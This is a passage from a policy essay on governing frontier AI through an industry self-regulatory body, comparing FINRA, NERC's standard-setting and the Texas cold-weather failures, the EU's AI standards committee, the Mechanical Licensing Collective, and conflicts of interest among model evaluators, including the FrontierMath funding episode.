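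FINRA's record does not settle how much a public majority on the board helps. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reports that a leading investor advocate, at a House hearing in March 2026, called FINRA's revision of its rulebook a "path towards securities industry appeasement". According to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* (2026), FINRA is moving certain firms from an examination every four years to one every six. FINRA also chose two outsiders with industry ties to review its enforcement work. These examples show that a public majority does not necessarily make a regulator strict, but they do not prove that the industry has captured FINRA, since less frequent examinations may be sensible for firms that rarely cause trouble.

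An independent majority on the board is still worth having because it prevents the companies from openly voting down a rule and forces them to persuade at least a few people who do not work for them. But it protects the public only if the independent members also control the committees and have staff who answer to them.

### The boards that Hassabis and Thomas propose

Hassabis's essay does not specify how the board's seats would be divided, and journalists have given different accounts of its membership. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a board of independent technical experts that would review models. Kahn mentions both experts and open-source representatives, and assumes that the AI companies would have seats too.

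Industry can control a board even when most of its members come from outside the large companies. A 13-seat board might have five independent experts, two open-source representatives and six people from the large companies. Seven of the 13 members would come from outside the large companies, but open-source developers are also an industry with products to release. If they join the large companies in opposing a rule, the experts lose 8–5. Open-source seats should therefore count as industry seats when assessing who controls the board.

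Hassabis wants eminent scientists on the board, while Thomas thinks independent governors need judgment, political skill and a talent for adversarial oversight more than academic distinction. Thomas seems to be right if the staff write the rules and the board only approves them and hears disputes. In Hassabis's version, the experts may review the models themselves, so the board would need much more technical knowledge and would be judging its own work whenever a company appealed.

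Thomas's board would leave out some of the firms it affects. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without seats or votes, because their staff could not get security clearances and Congress would not let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Companies that deploy open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would answer to the supervisor and take no part in the SRO. Excluding them would prevent them from weakening the SRO from within, but it would also mean that the closed-model companies could recommend rules for their open competitors, who would have to make their case to a government agency. Hassabis's plan treats open-source developers better in this respect.

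### Who should speak for everyone else

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) accepts that SROs could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Reserving board seats for smaller developers would partly address this by making it harder for the three large companies to write rules that only they can afford to follow. But no allocation of seats would make an SRO sufficient on its own, because its board can only decide matters within its mandate, and somebody else would have to handle the rest.

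*Fear Itself* (Wilkins 2026), also published by the Roosevelt Institute, calls for workers and civil society to be represented. It is not obvious how to do this. The NASD had investor governors before 1996, and they did not prevent the Nasdaq scandal. On a board of 13, the other 12 members could always outvote a single user or worker representative. But the representative would see the board's papers and, if confidentiality rules allowed it, could tell the public when the board was ignoring a problem.

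These groups also want different things. A business that uses AI mostly wants cheap and reliable models, and may oppose a test that delays a release. People who might die in a biological attack may not use AI. An engineer at an AI company may want protection for reporting dangers, while a translator may want limits on what AI is allowed to replace. If the body's mandate covers only catastrophic risk, the translator's representative would have little to vote on. But the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that people would not trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A wider mandate would give more groups a reason to want a seat, and would probably slow the body down.

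Smaller developers and open-source developers should elect their own members to industry seats, because their commercial interests are like those of the large companies. Users, workers and civil-society groups would gain more from helping to choose the independent members than from having one seat each. NERC does something similar by letting large and small electricity customers help elect its trustees. For an AI body, users, workers and civil-society groups could hold half the seats on the nominating committee, so that the candidates who reached the board would already have their support. These groups should also be able to require a public answer when they propose a rule, because the members they helped to choose would be independent of them as well as of industry.

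## How members vote on rules, and why rules come late

Directors usually vote on rules that other people have drafted. In the power industry and in European standard-setting, the companies that must follow a rule write it and vote on it before any board or agency does. They can weaken or stop the rule at this stage, even if the board is independent.

### Openness, balance and independence

*Openness* means that anyone a rule affects may take part in making it. *Balance* means that no single interest dominates the result. *Independence* means that the people who decide have no stake in the result.

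A committee can be open without being balanced or independent. Suppose an AI body lets anyone join the committee that writes its release tests for free. The committee meets online for three hours every Tuesday. Twelve developers each send two engineers, who attend as part of their jobs. A consumer group sends one volunteer, who quits by spring. Nobody has broken a rule, but all 24 remaining members work for companies that will have to take the tests.

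The body could improve the committee's balance by giving half the votes to cloud companies and business customers, but every voter would still have money at stake, so the committee would be no more independent. People with no stake often know too little to write a technical rule, which is why many bodies seek openness and balance in their committees and independence on their boards. For example, NERC, the power-grid regulator, has no industry seats on its board, but the industry writes the standards and votes on them.

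### How NERC makes a rule

NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) sets out these steps:

1. Anyone may request a new or changed standard. NERC's Standards Committee can accept the request, send it back, delay it, or reject it with written reasons. Before drafting starts, the public has 30 days to comment on the request.
2. The committee appoints a drafting team of industry experts. NERC's staff help the team but have no vote on it, and the committee may not tell the team to change the technical content.
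3. NERC publishes the draft for at least 45 days. Companies and others who want to vote join a ballot pool in the first 30 days and vote in the last ten.
4. At least 75% of the pool must respond. An abstention counts as a response.
5. The draft needs two-thirds of a weighted vote. If it fails, the team can revise it and hold another ballot, with no limit on the number of attempts.
6. The trustees adopt or reject the standard but may not edit it.
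7. FERC, the federal agency that supervises NERC, approves the standard or sends it back.

The comment periods alone take 75 days, or 105 if the draft needs a second ballot. Writing the draft, answering the comments and waiting for FERC take much longer.

For the weighted vote, NERC sorts voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators and small customers. A segment's score is the share of its votes in favour, leaving out abstentions and "no" votes that come without a comment. Every segment with at least ten voters has the same weight, and a smaller segment has a tenth of that weight for each voter.

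In this invented ballot on a rule that would require power plants to prepare for extreme cold, four segments cast no votes, so the calculation excludes them.

| Segment | Yes | No | Share in favour | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 190 | 10 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Utilities that supply customers | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Utilities that rely on others' power lines | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
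| Generators | 12 | 48 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Brokers | 8 | 12 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Grid operators | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Total | 325 | 100 | | 5.5 | 3.45 |

More than three-quarters of the voters approve, but the weighted result is 3.45 divided by 5.5, or 62.7%, so the rule fails. If all ten transmission owners who voted no switched to yes, the result would rise only to 63.6%. If 13 generators switched instead, it would reach exactly two-thirds and the rule would pass. The supporters therefore have to bargain with the generators, who would pay for the rule.

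The weighting has a good reason, since on a simple headcount 200 transmission owners could force costs on everyone else. But the weighting balances parts of the industry against each other more than it balances the industry against the public. Six of the ten segments are for companies and organizations that run the grid or trade power on it. Large customers, small customers, government bodies and regional reliability organizations have one each. If all ten segments vote, the six have 60%, which is too little to pass a rule if the other four all oppose it. If the two customer segments don't vote, only eight segments count, and the six have 75%, which is enough.

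Low turnout can also hold up a rule. NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes a hypothetical vote of 134 to 36 in favour that fails because 98 of the 275 people in the pool did not return ballots. Under the manual, NERC is to keep voting open until enough ballots arrive, so in practice opponents who don't vote can delay a rule but can't defeat it that way.

### The ballot that overrode FERC

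In 2007 FERC ordered NERC to change a standard on how much power the grid's equipment can safely carry. For critical lines, owners would have to identify the component that limited the line and say how much more power the line could carry without that limit. Grid operators could then judge the risk of loading a line heavily. Some companies objected that this was a commercial matter and had little to do with reliability. FERC rejected the argument, and nobody asked for a rehearing.

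An industry team wrote the new standard, and in November 2008 it won 70.01% of the weighted vote. Under the rules of the time, a single "no" vote with reasons required a second ballot. In that ballot, in December, support fell to 57.37%, and the project ended. Some opponents had repeated the argument that FERC had already rejected. NERC's committee then started again with a draft that left out the disputed requirement. It told the drafters to "consider" what FERC had ordered.

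FERC responded in March 2010 with its *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* (2010), which gave NERC 90 days to propose a fix. FERC objected that just over a third of the voters could block an order from a federal agency. It also pointed out that members could defeat an order less visibly, by approving a standard whose volunteer drafters had ignored it. The trustees would then have to choose between a standard that did not comply and no standard at all. Mondaq's *FERC confirms that NERC must comply with its directives regarding reliability standards* (2010) explains that FERC confirmed its position in September 2010. FERC was not trying to dictate the wording of standards, but NERC could not satisfy an order by considering it and deciding not to comply.

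An exception in NERC's rules, Section 321, now lets the trustees take over when a failed ballot is holding up something FERC has ordered. The trustees first used it in August 2024, after members had voted down a standard on how solar, wind and battery plants must behave during grid disturbances. FERC's deadline was that November.

### The cold-weather standards

The dispute over line ratings delayed one technical requirement, but the delay in making power plants prepare for winter was far longer and contributed to a disaster.

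Between 1 and 4 February 2011, 210 generating units on the main Texas grid shut down, lost output or failed to start in freezing weather. On 2 February the grid operator cut off power to about 3.2 million customers to keep the whole system from collapsing. In August, a joint report by FERC and NERC staff made 32 recommendations for power and gas companies, including better insulation and inspections before each winter. Many of the same plants had failed in a freeze in December 1989. The state regulator recommended winter preparations after that freeze but did not require them, and companies gradually let them lapse. The staff found that no state, regional or NERC rule directly required a generator to prepare for winter.

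NERC considered a binding standard in 2012 and 2013 but issued a voluntary guideline instead. After another cold spell strained the grid in the south-central states in January 2018, FERC and NERC staff recommended a mandatory standard in July 2019. NERC's drafting team was still working on it when a much worse storm arrived in February 2021.

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some of them for days. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many from hypothermia. Across Texas and the neighbouring grids, 1,045 generating units failed or lost output. The joint inquiry found that freezing equipment was the most common cause, followed by problems with fuel, mainly natural gas. About four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures in which the unit was supposed to be able to run.

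In August 2021 FERC approved the first binding rules, which required generators to have a cold-weather plan and train their staff. They took effect in April 2023. A stronger standard, EOP-012, requires new plants to be able to run for 12 hours in the extreme cold expected at their location, and existing plants to be able to run for one hour or have a plan to correct the problem. FERC approved it in February 2023 but ordered NERC to tighten it, because the deadlines were too long and owners could exempt themselves for vaguely defined technical, commercial or operational reasons. In June 2024 FERC approved a revised version and ordered more changes within nine months. It approved the third version in September 2025, 14 years after the staff report.

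Industry reluctance explains part of the delay. Generators in Texas compete on price, so a company that paid to winterize its plants while its rivals did not would have been at a disadvantage. The industry also drafts the rules and votes on them, and this process produced the loose exemptions that FERC objected to in 2023.

The engineering also posed difficulties. Many southern plants stand in the open air because they would overheat in summer if enclosed, and a standard has to specify a temperature and a tolerable cost for plants of very different ages. But engineers knew how to protect plants from the cold, since plants in Minnesota and Canada run through much colder winters. Even with a NERC standard, part of the problem would have remained, because neither NERC nor FERC can make gas wells prepare for winter.

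FERC's inaction probably explains more of the decade of delay than either of these. FERC had been able to order standards since 2005 and had done so for line ratings in 2007. By the time its staff reported on the Texas failures in 2011, it had established that ballots could not defeat its orders. Yet it did not order a winter standard in 2011, or in 2019, when its staff recommended one. Action came faster after the February 2021 storm put pressure on everyone. The Texas legislature passed its own winterization law in about four months.

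The ballots and drafting teams help explain why FERC had to send the standard back twice. NERC is now trying to speed up its process. In February 2026, its trustees accepted a set of reforms that includes a review of priorities twice a year (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*). But the industry also votes on changes to the process manual, and one set of amendments needed two ballots before it passed by 183 votes to 7 (RTO Insider, *NERC's Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot*).

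### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

A similar process is under way for AI. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to manage risks, use suitable data and allow human oversight, but it leaves the technical details to standards. Companies that follow these standards get the legal presumption described earlier, called a *presumption of conformity*. Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021 to write the standards.

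Working groups draft the standards by consensus, and national delegations vote on them. Each delegation takes its position from a committee in its own country, which companies can join. This gives large companies an advantage, because a multinational can join the committee in every country where it has an office, while a small German firm can join only the German one. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions at a meeting and it turned out that "they all have the same line manager".

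JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) compiled one. The group searched LinkedIn for people who said they worked on the committee, and added people whom others named in posts or conference programmes. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each.

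The list was incomplete, since the committee had more than 200 experts at the time. It may also overstate the corporate share, because consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn. In its reply, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

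But a year later, in February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. It relied on a questionnaire the committee circulated in March 2025. The results are on a platform that only participants can open, so outsiders can't check how many people answered. The two counts may also classify people differently. For example, someone who calls themselves an independent expert in a questionnaire could be a consultant to technology companies.

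The national committees provide better evidence, because they control the votes and some of them publish their membership lists. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than half the members of the French and British committees came from industry, as did 30 of the 52 on the Dutch one. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Fewer people do the work than these numbers suggest. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people followed the drafting and at most five wrote the standards.

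Four organizations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental groups, have a legal right to take part and receive EU money to do so, but they have no vote. They still have some influence, since the small-business organization chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management, and the trade unions' representative leads the group on inclusiveness. However, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that most experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation, including the time required and the opaque process.

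Anyone can apply to join JTC 21 through a national body, and the committee is somewhat more balanced than most standards committees. But it is not independent, and the Commission does not want it to be. When the Ombudsman asked whether the committee could follow the conflict-of-interest rules that bind the Commission's own expert groups, the Commission answered that this would exclude the companies that make AI systems and deprive the committee of the expertise it needs.

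### Why the AI standards are late

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, but the committee missed that date by a wide margin.

Part of the delay came from a dispute over quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. Large American technology companies wanted Europe to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, according to an expert who sat on both committees. A Microsoft employee had edited both that standard and the corresponding European one. Other experts objected that the international standard covered how an organization runs itself, while the AI Act covers the safety of products. The standard also defined risk as risk to the organization, so a company might have weighed people's rights against its own profits. The Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable. The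 dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

Some committee members suspected large companies of stalling to keep the work at the international level, where they have more influence. They may be right, but the evidence is a few interviews, and there are innocent explanations. Nobody had written EU product standards to protect fundamental rights before, and engineers have no agreed way to measure how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail. In late 2025 the committee adopted a new timetable with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

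Regulation 2026/1744 then accommodated the delay by postponing the main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Duties for some other systems will start in August 2028. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had officially recognised the first standard for high-risk AI, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). This was EN 18286, the quality-management standard that the committee had argued over.

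The postponement was reasonable for small companies, which depend on standards to find out how to comply. But it also let companies that disliked the duties benefit from every month the standards were late. This can slow the work even if nobody stalls deliberately, because the members who want a quick result have less reason to push.

The European Commission could still use its power to write its own specifications. In its February 2026 reply, it said it was concerned about the delay but had no plan to do so, and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. The committee therefore risks little by being late.

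### Deadlines with a fallback

A *fallback rule* is one that takes effect if the industry body does not produce an acceptable rule of its own in time. It is useful mainly because it changes what members are choosing between when they vote. In the invented vote on winter rules, some generators voted no because having no rule was cheaper than the draft. If FERC could have imposed its own version, they would have had to choose between the draft and whatever FERC wrote, and many would probably have voted for the draft.

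Thomas would give the supervisor of an AI body this power, which FERC lacks. The European and Texan delays suggest that the power is not enough if the agency can choose not to use it. FERC did not use even the weaker power it had. A statute should therefore leave the agency as little choice as possible about whether to use the power.

For example, Congress could give an AI body 120 days to submit a rule on testing models for help with cyberattacks. The supervisor would publish its own draft after 60 days, so that companies could comment on it and see what rule they might face. If the body submitted nothing acceptable by day 120, the supervisor would have until day 180 to finish its draft. If the supervisor also missed its deadline, a simple requirement in the statute would take effect, such as testing by government evaluators before release. Companies would then have no reason to hope that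 both the body and the supervisor would be late.

A fallback rule written in a rush can be a bad one. A test that fails harmless models would cost companies money, and one that misses dangerous models would give the public false confidence. The fallback should therefore be temporary, and the industry body should be able to replace it at any time with a rule that the supervisor judges to be at least as protective. The body would want to act quickly because its members would have to follow the government's rule in the meantime.

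### Funded seats and published votes

Money for civil society matters more in a drafting committee than on a board, because the people who write the text have most of the influence. The EU's grants for this are small. The Commission pays an average of €366,000 a year to the trade unions' organization and €1.37 million to the consumers' organization, and this money has to cover standards for every industry, including toys and machinery. Thomas's benchmark for one good AI engineer, about $1 million a year, is more than double the unions' grant.

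An AI body could pay for civil-society experts out of its levy on the industry, with a separate panel choosing them so that the companies could not pick their own critics. It could also give the experts votes, whose weight under a formula like NERC's would depend on how many of them voted. The 13 developers in the earlier example would form two segments, one of three large developers and one of ten small ones. Ten business customers and ten civil-society groups would form two more. The three large developers would count for only 0.3 of a segment because there are fewer than ten of them, and the other three segments would count fully.

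Suppose all the customers and civil-society groups support a safety rule and the three large developers oppose it. The rule then needs the votes of two of the ten small developers to reach two-thirds. If only four of the ten civil-society groups can afford to take part, it needs the votes of four small developers, which is a good argument for paying people to attend.

Funding may not be enough on subjects such as discrimination, because choosing an acceptable level of bias is political. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal for a "twin track", in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of standards for digital services. Ordinary standards bodies would keep the tasks they do well, such as making sure that products work together. The same division would suit an AI body,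 with engineers settling how to run a test and the supervisor deciding how much risk is acceptable.

Published votes would let outsiders see who was blocking a rule. NERC's manual requires it to post all comments on a draft and the drafting team's answers. Some members also publish their own positions. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026) records that the council voted in July 2026 against a revision of the solar, wind and battery standard, which passed with 88.12% approval.

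JTC 21 is much more secretive. Its minutes are not public, consultants do not have to name their clients, and its internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission argues that drafts are not yet law and that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards organizations, which sell what they publish. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

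An AI body should keep its test questions confidential, as Hassabis proposes, so that companies can't train their models on them. But it would have no such reason to hide each voter's employer, paying clients and vote. Publishing these details has limited effect on its own, though. NERC's members voted down the line-ratings standard in a recorded ballot, gave their reasons in writing, and reconsidered only after FERC ordered them to.

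## Conflicts of interest among board members, staff and evaluators

If an AI oversight body published the employer and clients of everyone who votes on its rules, outsiders could see who had a stake in a rule. Its board members, staff and model evaluators have stakes too, and disclosing those stakes may not be enough.

A *conflict of interest* exists when someone who must decide on behalf of others also has a private interest that could sway the decision. The person need not have done anything wrong. A judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict from the start and should step aside, even if they would have been fair.

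### Four kinds of conflict

*Financial* conflicts are the easiest to see. An evaluator who owns $2 million of shares in an AI developer loses $200,000 if a failed test cuts the share price by 10%. A *career* conflict may involve no money today, but a tester who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason not to annoy it. A *political* conflict arises when someone owes their post to an official or a party and could lose it over an unwelcome finding.

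An *ideological* conflict comes from a strong prior belief about the answer. One evaluator may think nobody should build more powerful AI, while another may think talk of catastrophe is nonsense. Each could read the same ambiguous test result as proof of their own view.

Selling shares can remove a financial conflict of interest, but it doesn't address strong beliefs about AI, which are often why people took the job. It is better to limit what people with such beliefs can decide. Under the proposal by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, an independent verification organization (IVO) would not choose which risks deserve regulation, but would apply criteria set by lawmakers.

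Evaluators can also write down their questions, measurements and pass mark before running a test, which makes it harder for them, whatever their views, to reinterpret a result they dislike. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, recommends this practice.

### Remedies, from weakest to strongest

Suppose an engineer leaves a developer with $2 million of its shares. Six months later, the engineer joins an organization that is about to test the developer's next model. The organization has six possible remedies:

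1. **Disclosure.** It tells readers about the shares and the old job, and the engineer works on the test anyway.
2. **Recusal.** The engineer stays out of work on the former employer but can test other companies' models.
3. **Divestment.** The engineer sells the shares. This ends the financial conflict but leaves old friendships and any hope of going back.
4. **A cooling-off period.** The engineer must wait, perhaps two years, before working on the former employer. A similar rule can stop evaluators from taking a job with a developer they have just tested.
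5. **A cap on staff from industry.** The organization can hire the engineer, but former developer staff may fill only a certain share of its posts, such as a quarter.
6. **Exclusion.** The organization hires nobody who has worked for a developer.

The order is approximate, because a cap limits a group's influence but does not address the conflicts of the people it allows in. Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and the one companies accept most readily.

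### Whether disclosure works

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the disclosure of conflicts of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). They asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar and paid them for accuracy. The guessers saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so advisers who could examine it closely gave them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate. Others earned more if the guess was high, and only some of the guessers they advised knew this.

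Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and advisers whose conflict was known to the guessers suggested $24.16. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who didn't know about it.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected guessers to discount what they heard, and may also have felt free to mislead people who had received fair warning.

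In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it. Disclosure may therefore work better at discouraging conflicts than at warning readers.

Professional evaluators probably would not exaggerate as freely as students in a one-off game, because they have reputations to lose and some of their readers can check their work. But a juror is in much the same position as the guessers in that game, and under SB 813 a jury may see an IVO's audit as evidence. Jurors who learned that the auditor used to work for the defendant still would not know how far to discount the audit.

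### The Mechanical Licensing Collective

When somebody plays a song on a streaming service, the service owes money for both the recording and the song itself, meaning the words and music. Part of the payment for the song is the *mechanical royalty*, which goes to the publisher and songwriter. To pay it out, the MLC has to *match* each recording to a song and find the song's owners, which is difficult because services often know who performed a song but not who wrote it.

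Before the MLC opened in 2021, services held royalties whose owners they could not find. The Music Modernization Act offered them protection from lawsuits over past use if they handed the money over. Twenty services transferred $424,384,787 in February 2021, as Cantrell (2021) reported in *The MLC Receives $424 Million In Historical Unmatched Royalties From DSPs*.

The law (published on GovInfo) requires the MLC to hold unmatched money for at least three years while it looks for the owners. It must then distribute what is left to the owners it has found, in proportion to their market shares. An owner who turns up after the payout can no longer claim the money.

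Suppose $1 million from one month is still unclaimed, and one publisher's songs earned a quarter of the royalties that the MLC paid for that month. The publisher would receive $250,000 for songs it does not own. It would have to pass at least half to its songwriters, so it could keep up to $125,000. If the MLC had found every owner, the publisher would have received none of this money.

Large publishers also have the best systems for registering their songs, so little of the unclaimed money is likely to be theirs. Independent songwriters and publishers therefore complained, fearing that the major publishers would profit at their expense, according to Billboard's report on the Copyright Office's advice about unmatched royalties.

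Publishers hold ten of the board's 14 voting seats. Songwriters who have kept the rights to their own songs hold the other four. A publishers' trade association, a songwriters' association and the streaming services each have a seat without a vote. The board has no independent members.

The songwriters on the board provide less balance on unclaimed royalties than they seem to, because they own songs and would also receive a share of the money. The owners nobody has found would lose, and they cannot sit on the board. The streaming services owe the same royalties whoever receives them, so they are neutral about the payout, but they have a reason to want a cheap search because they pay for it.

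### The collective's safeguards

Congress wrote several protections against this problem into the law. The MLC's officers may not work for a board member or any company a board member represents. The MLC must list unmatched songs on a public website and give 90 days' notice before it distributes unclaimed money.

A committee of five copyright owners and five songwriters writes the policy for that money, but the board appoints its members and must approve the policy. In January 2026, MusicRow's *The MLC Reveals Advisory Committee Updates* reported the reappointment of an executive from Sony Music Publishing, one of the largest publishers. The committee's chair runs PEN Music Group, a much smaller publisher.

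The board also has a recusal rule, but it does not cover the main conflict. The MLC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals mostly with contracts, such as a deal to buy software from a director's company. Under the policy, an owner does not have a conflict merely because they receive royalties in the ordinary course of the MLC's work. A critic could argue that receiving a share of other people's royalties is not part of that ordinary course, but the board would decide the question, because a conflict exists only if the board finds one.

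The exemption is practical because every voting member owns songs or represents a company that does. If ownership counted as a conflict, all 14 would have to leave the room.

The policy is also more lenient when more directors have a conflict. If one or two directors have a stake in a contract, they must stay out of the discussion and the vote. If three or more have a stake, they can ask to take part, and they may vote if an outside expert finds the contract fair. Recusal works when a conflict affects a few people, but not when being on the board itself creates the conflict.

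### Whether the search has suffered

The MLC (2025) reported in a letter to the Copyright Office that it had matched about $314 million of the money transferred in 2021, which it now put at $397.2 million in total. It had paid out about $223 million of that total, so roughly $174 million had not yet reached an owner. It had matched 91.6% of the royalties earned since 2021.

The success of the search depends heavily on how much a recording has earned. The MLC had matched more than 99% of the royalties from recordings that had earned over $5,000 since 2021, but only 63% for those that had earned less than $100. Publishers neglecting the search for small owners would produce this pattern, but so would an honest search, since it makes sense to look first for the owners of valuable songs. According to the MLC's *Looking One Year Ahead*, fewer than 5% of the recordings that remain unmatched have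 earned more than $1, and the rest have earned five or six cents each on average, too little for anyone to spend much on finding their owners.

The MLC has also held unclaimed royalties for longer than it had to. The Copyright Office advised it to hold them for at least five years after its claims website was fully working. Publishers correctly told their critics that three years was a minimum, although the law does require a payout eventually. The MLC's *Market Share Distributions* schedules the first payouts for April 2027, starting with royalties from January 2021. The MLC will have held that money for more than six years, although the board could have started distributing it by early 2024.

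This is fairly good evidence that the directors have not rushed to take the money. But the Copyright Office was reviewing the MLC's designation from January 2024 to mid-2026, and songwriters' groups were watching closely, so the delay does not show how the board would behave without that scrutiny. The matching figures also come from the MLC itself.

### The review

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, must review the MLC's designation every five years. Billboard reported that songwriters' groups welcomed the longer wait in the Office's advice on unclaimed money but complained that the advice "did not address the inherent dangers of conflicts of interest present" on the board. During the review, the Artist Rights Institute (2025), an advocacy group, asked for regular outside checks on matching and payment, with published results. It also wanted the MLC to publish its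 committees' recommendations and explain what the board did with them.

The MLC replied that its conflict policy was adequate, that its results were good and that more than 1,100 copyright owners had endorsed it. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) received more than 60 comments, most of which strongly supported the MLC and its counterpart for the streaming services. The Office continued both designations on 3 June 2026.

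The Office called the new licensing system "a great success" overall, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation*. It recommended better database tools and more disclosure of matching rates and of how the MLC invests the money it holds. These changes would help outsiders check the search, but they would not change the publishers' incentive.

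The Office could have done little about the board. The MLC (2026) notes that the Register cannot change its governance structure, which Congress fixed in the statute. The Register can choose another organization, but the law favours the one backed by the owners with the largest share of the market. In 2019 a rival group, the American Music Licensing Collective, applied and lost to the MLC, which had far more of that support. The largest publishers therefore come close to having a veto over the MLC's replacement, the threat that is supposed to discipline them.

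The MLC has made one change itself. Under the rules described in its *Governance*, songwriters will select the songwriter members of the board and committees. This makes those members more independent of the publishers, but it does not give the missing owners a representative.

SoundExchange, which handles royalties for recordings, divides its board equally between record companies and performers, so the companies cannot outvote the performers. It still has a milder form of the same conflict, because federal regulations let it put money that goes unclaimed for three years toward its running costs, which reduces the deduction from everyone else's royalties. Equal representation on the board does not protect performers whom SoundExchange cannot find, such as a session singer it has been unable to trace.

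Congress could have dealt with the MLC's conflict by sending unclaimed royalties to someone other than the people in charge of finding their owners, such as a hardship fund for songwriters. Directors would then not have needed to recuse themselves or sell anything. An AI body should likewise send fines to the Treasury or to people harmed by the violation. If fines reduced members' dues, each company would profit when a rival was punished, and the large companies would have a reason to aim enforcement at members with few votes.

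Recusal would be useful to an AI body in cases about a single company. Directors from the accused company should stay out, as should those from its close competitors, who would gain if it lost. But a general rule, such as one on release tests, affects every developer, so all the industry members would have to recuse. For general rules, the protection has to come from the number of independent members.

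### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them and their solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, conceded in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. OpenAI had agreed orally not to train its models on the problems, and Epoch was holding some problems back as a check.

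Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. However, the public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Epoch suggested several innocent explanations, including that OpenAI had used more computing power and a different selection of problems.

Earlier disclosure would have been fairer to the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused to take part. But readers who knew everything on 20 December would still have had to guess how far to discount OpenAI's 25% score. A score on problems that OpenAI had never seen would have removed most of the guesswork. Benchmark makers should therefore treat access to the answers as a conflict of interest separate from the money.

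### Credits, jobs and shares

Evaluators depend on developers for access to models as well as for fees. Developers often provide this access free, along with computing credits. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations but has used free access and credits from them.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat gifts from a provider as a form of dependence, because the provider can withdraw them. They examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. Evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, money and model access behind them never had more than partial independence.

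This finding follows partly from how Adan and colleagues define independence. They count an evaluator as independent only if it can keep testing without risking its access, so an evaluator with revocable access was bound to score badly. The definition is still reasonable, because a tester who expects to lose access after a harsh report has a motive to soften it, even if the developer never makes a threat. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants more leniently, counting them as under the evaluator's control for the funded period. But a foundation that is worried about AI can decline to renew a grant, so grantees who know its concerns may also have a motive to adjust their reports.

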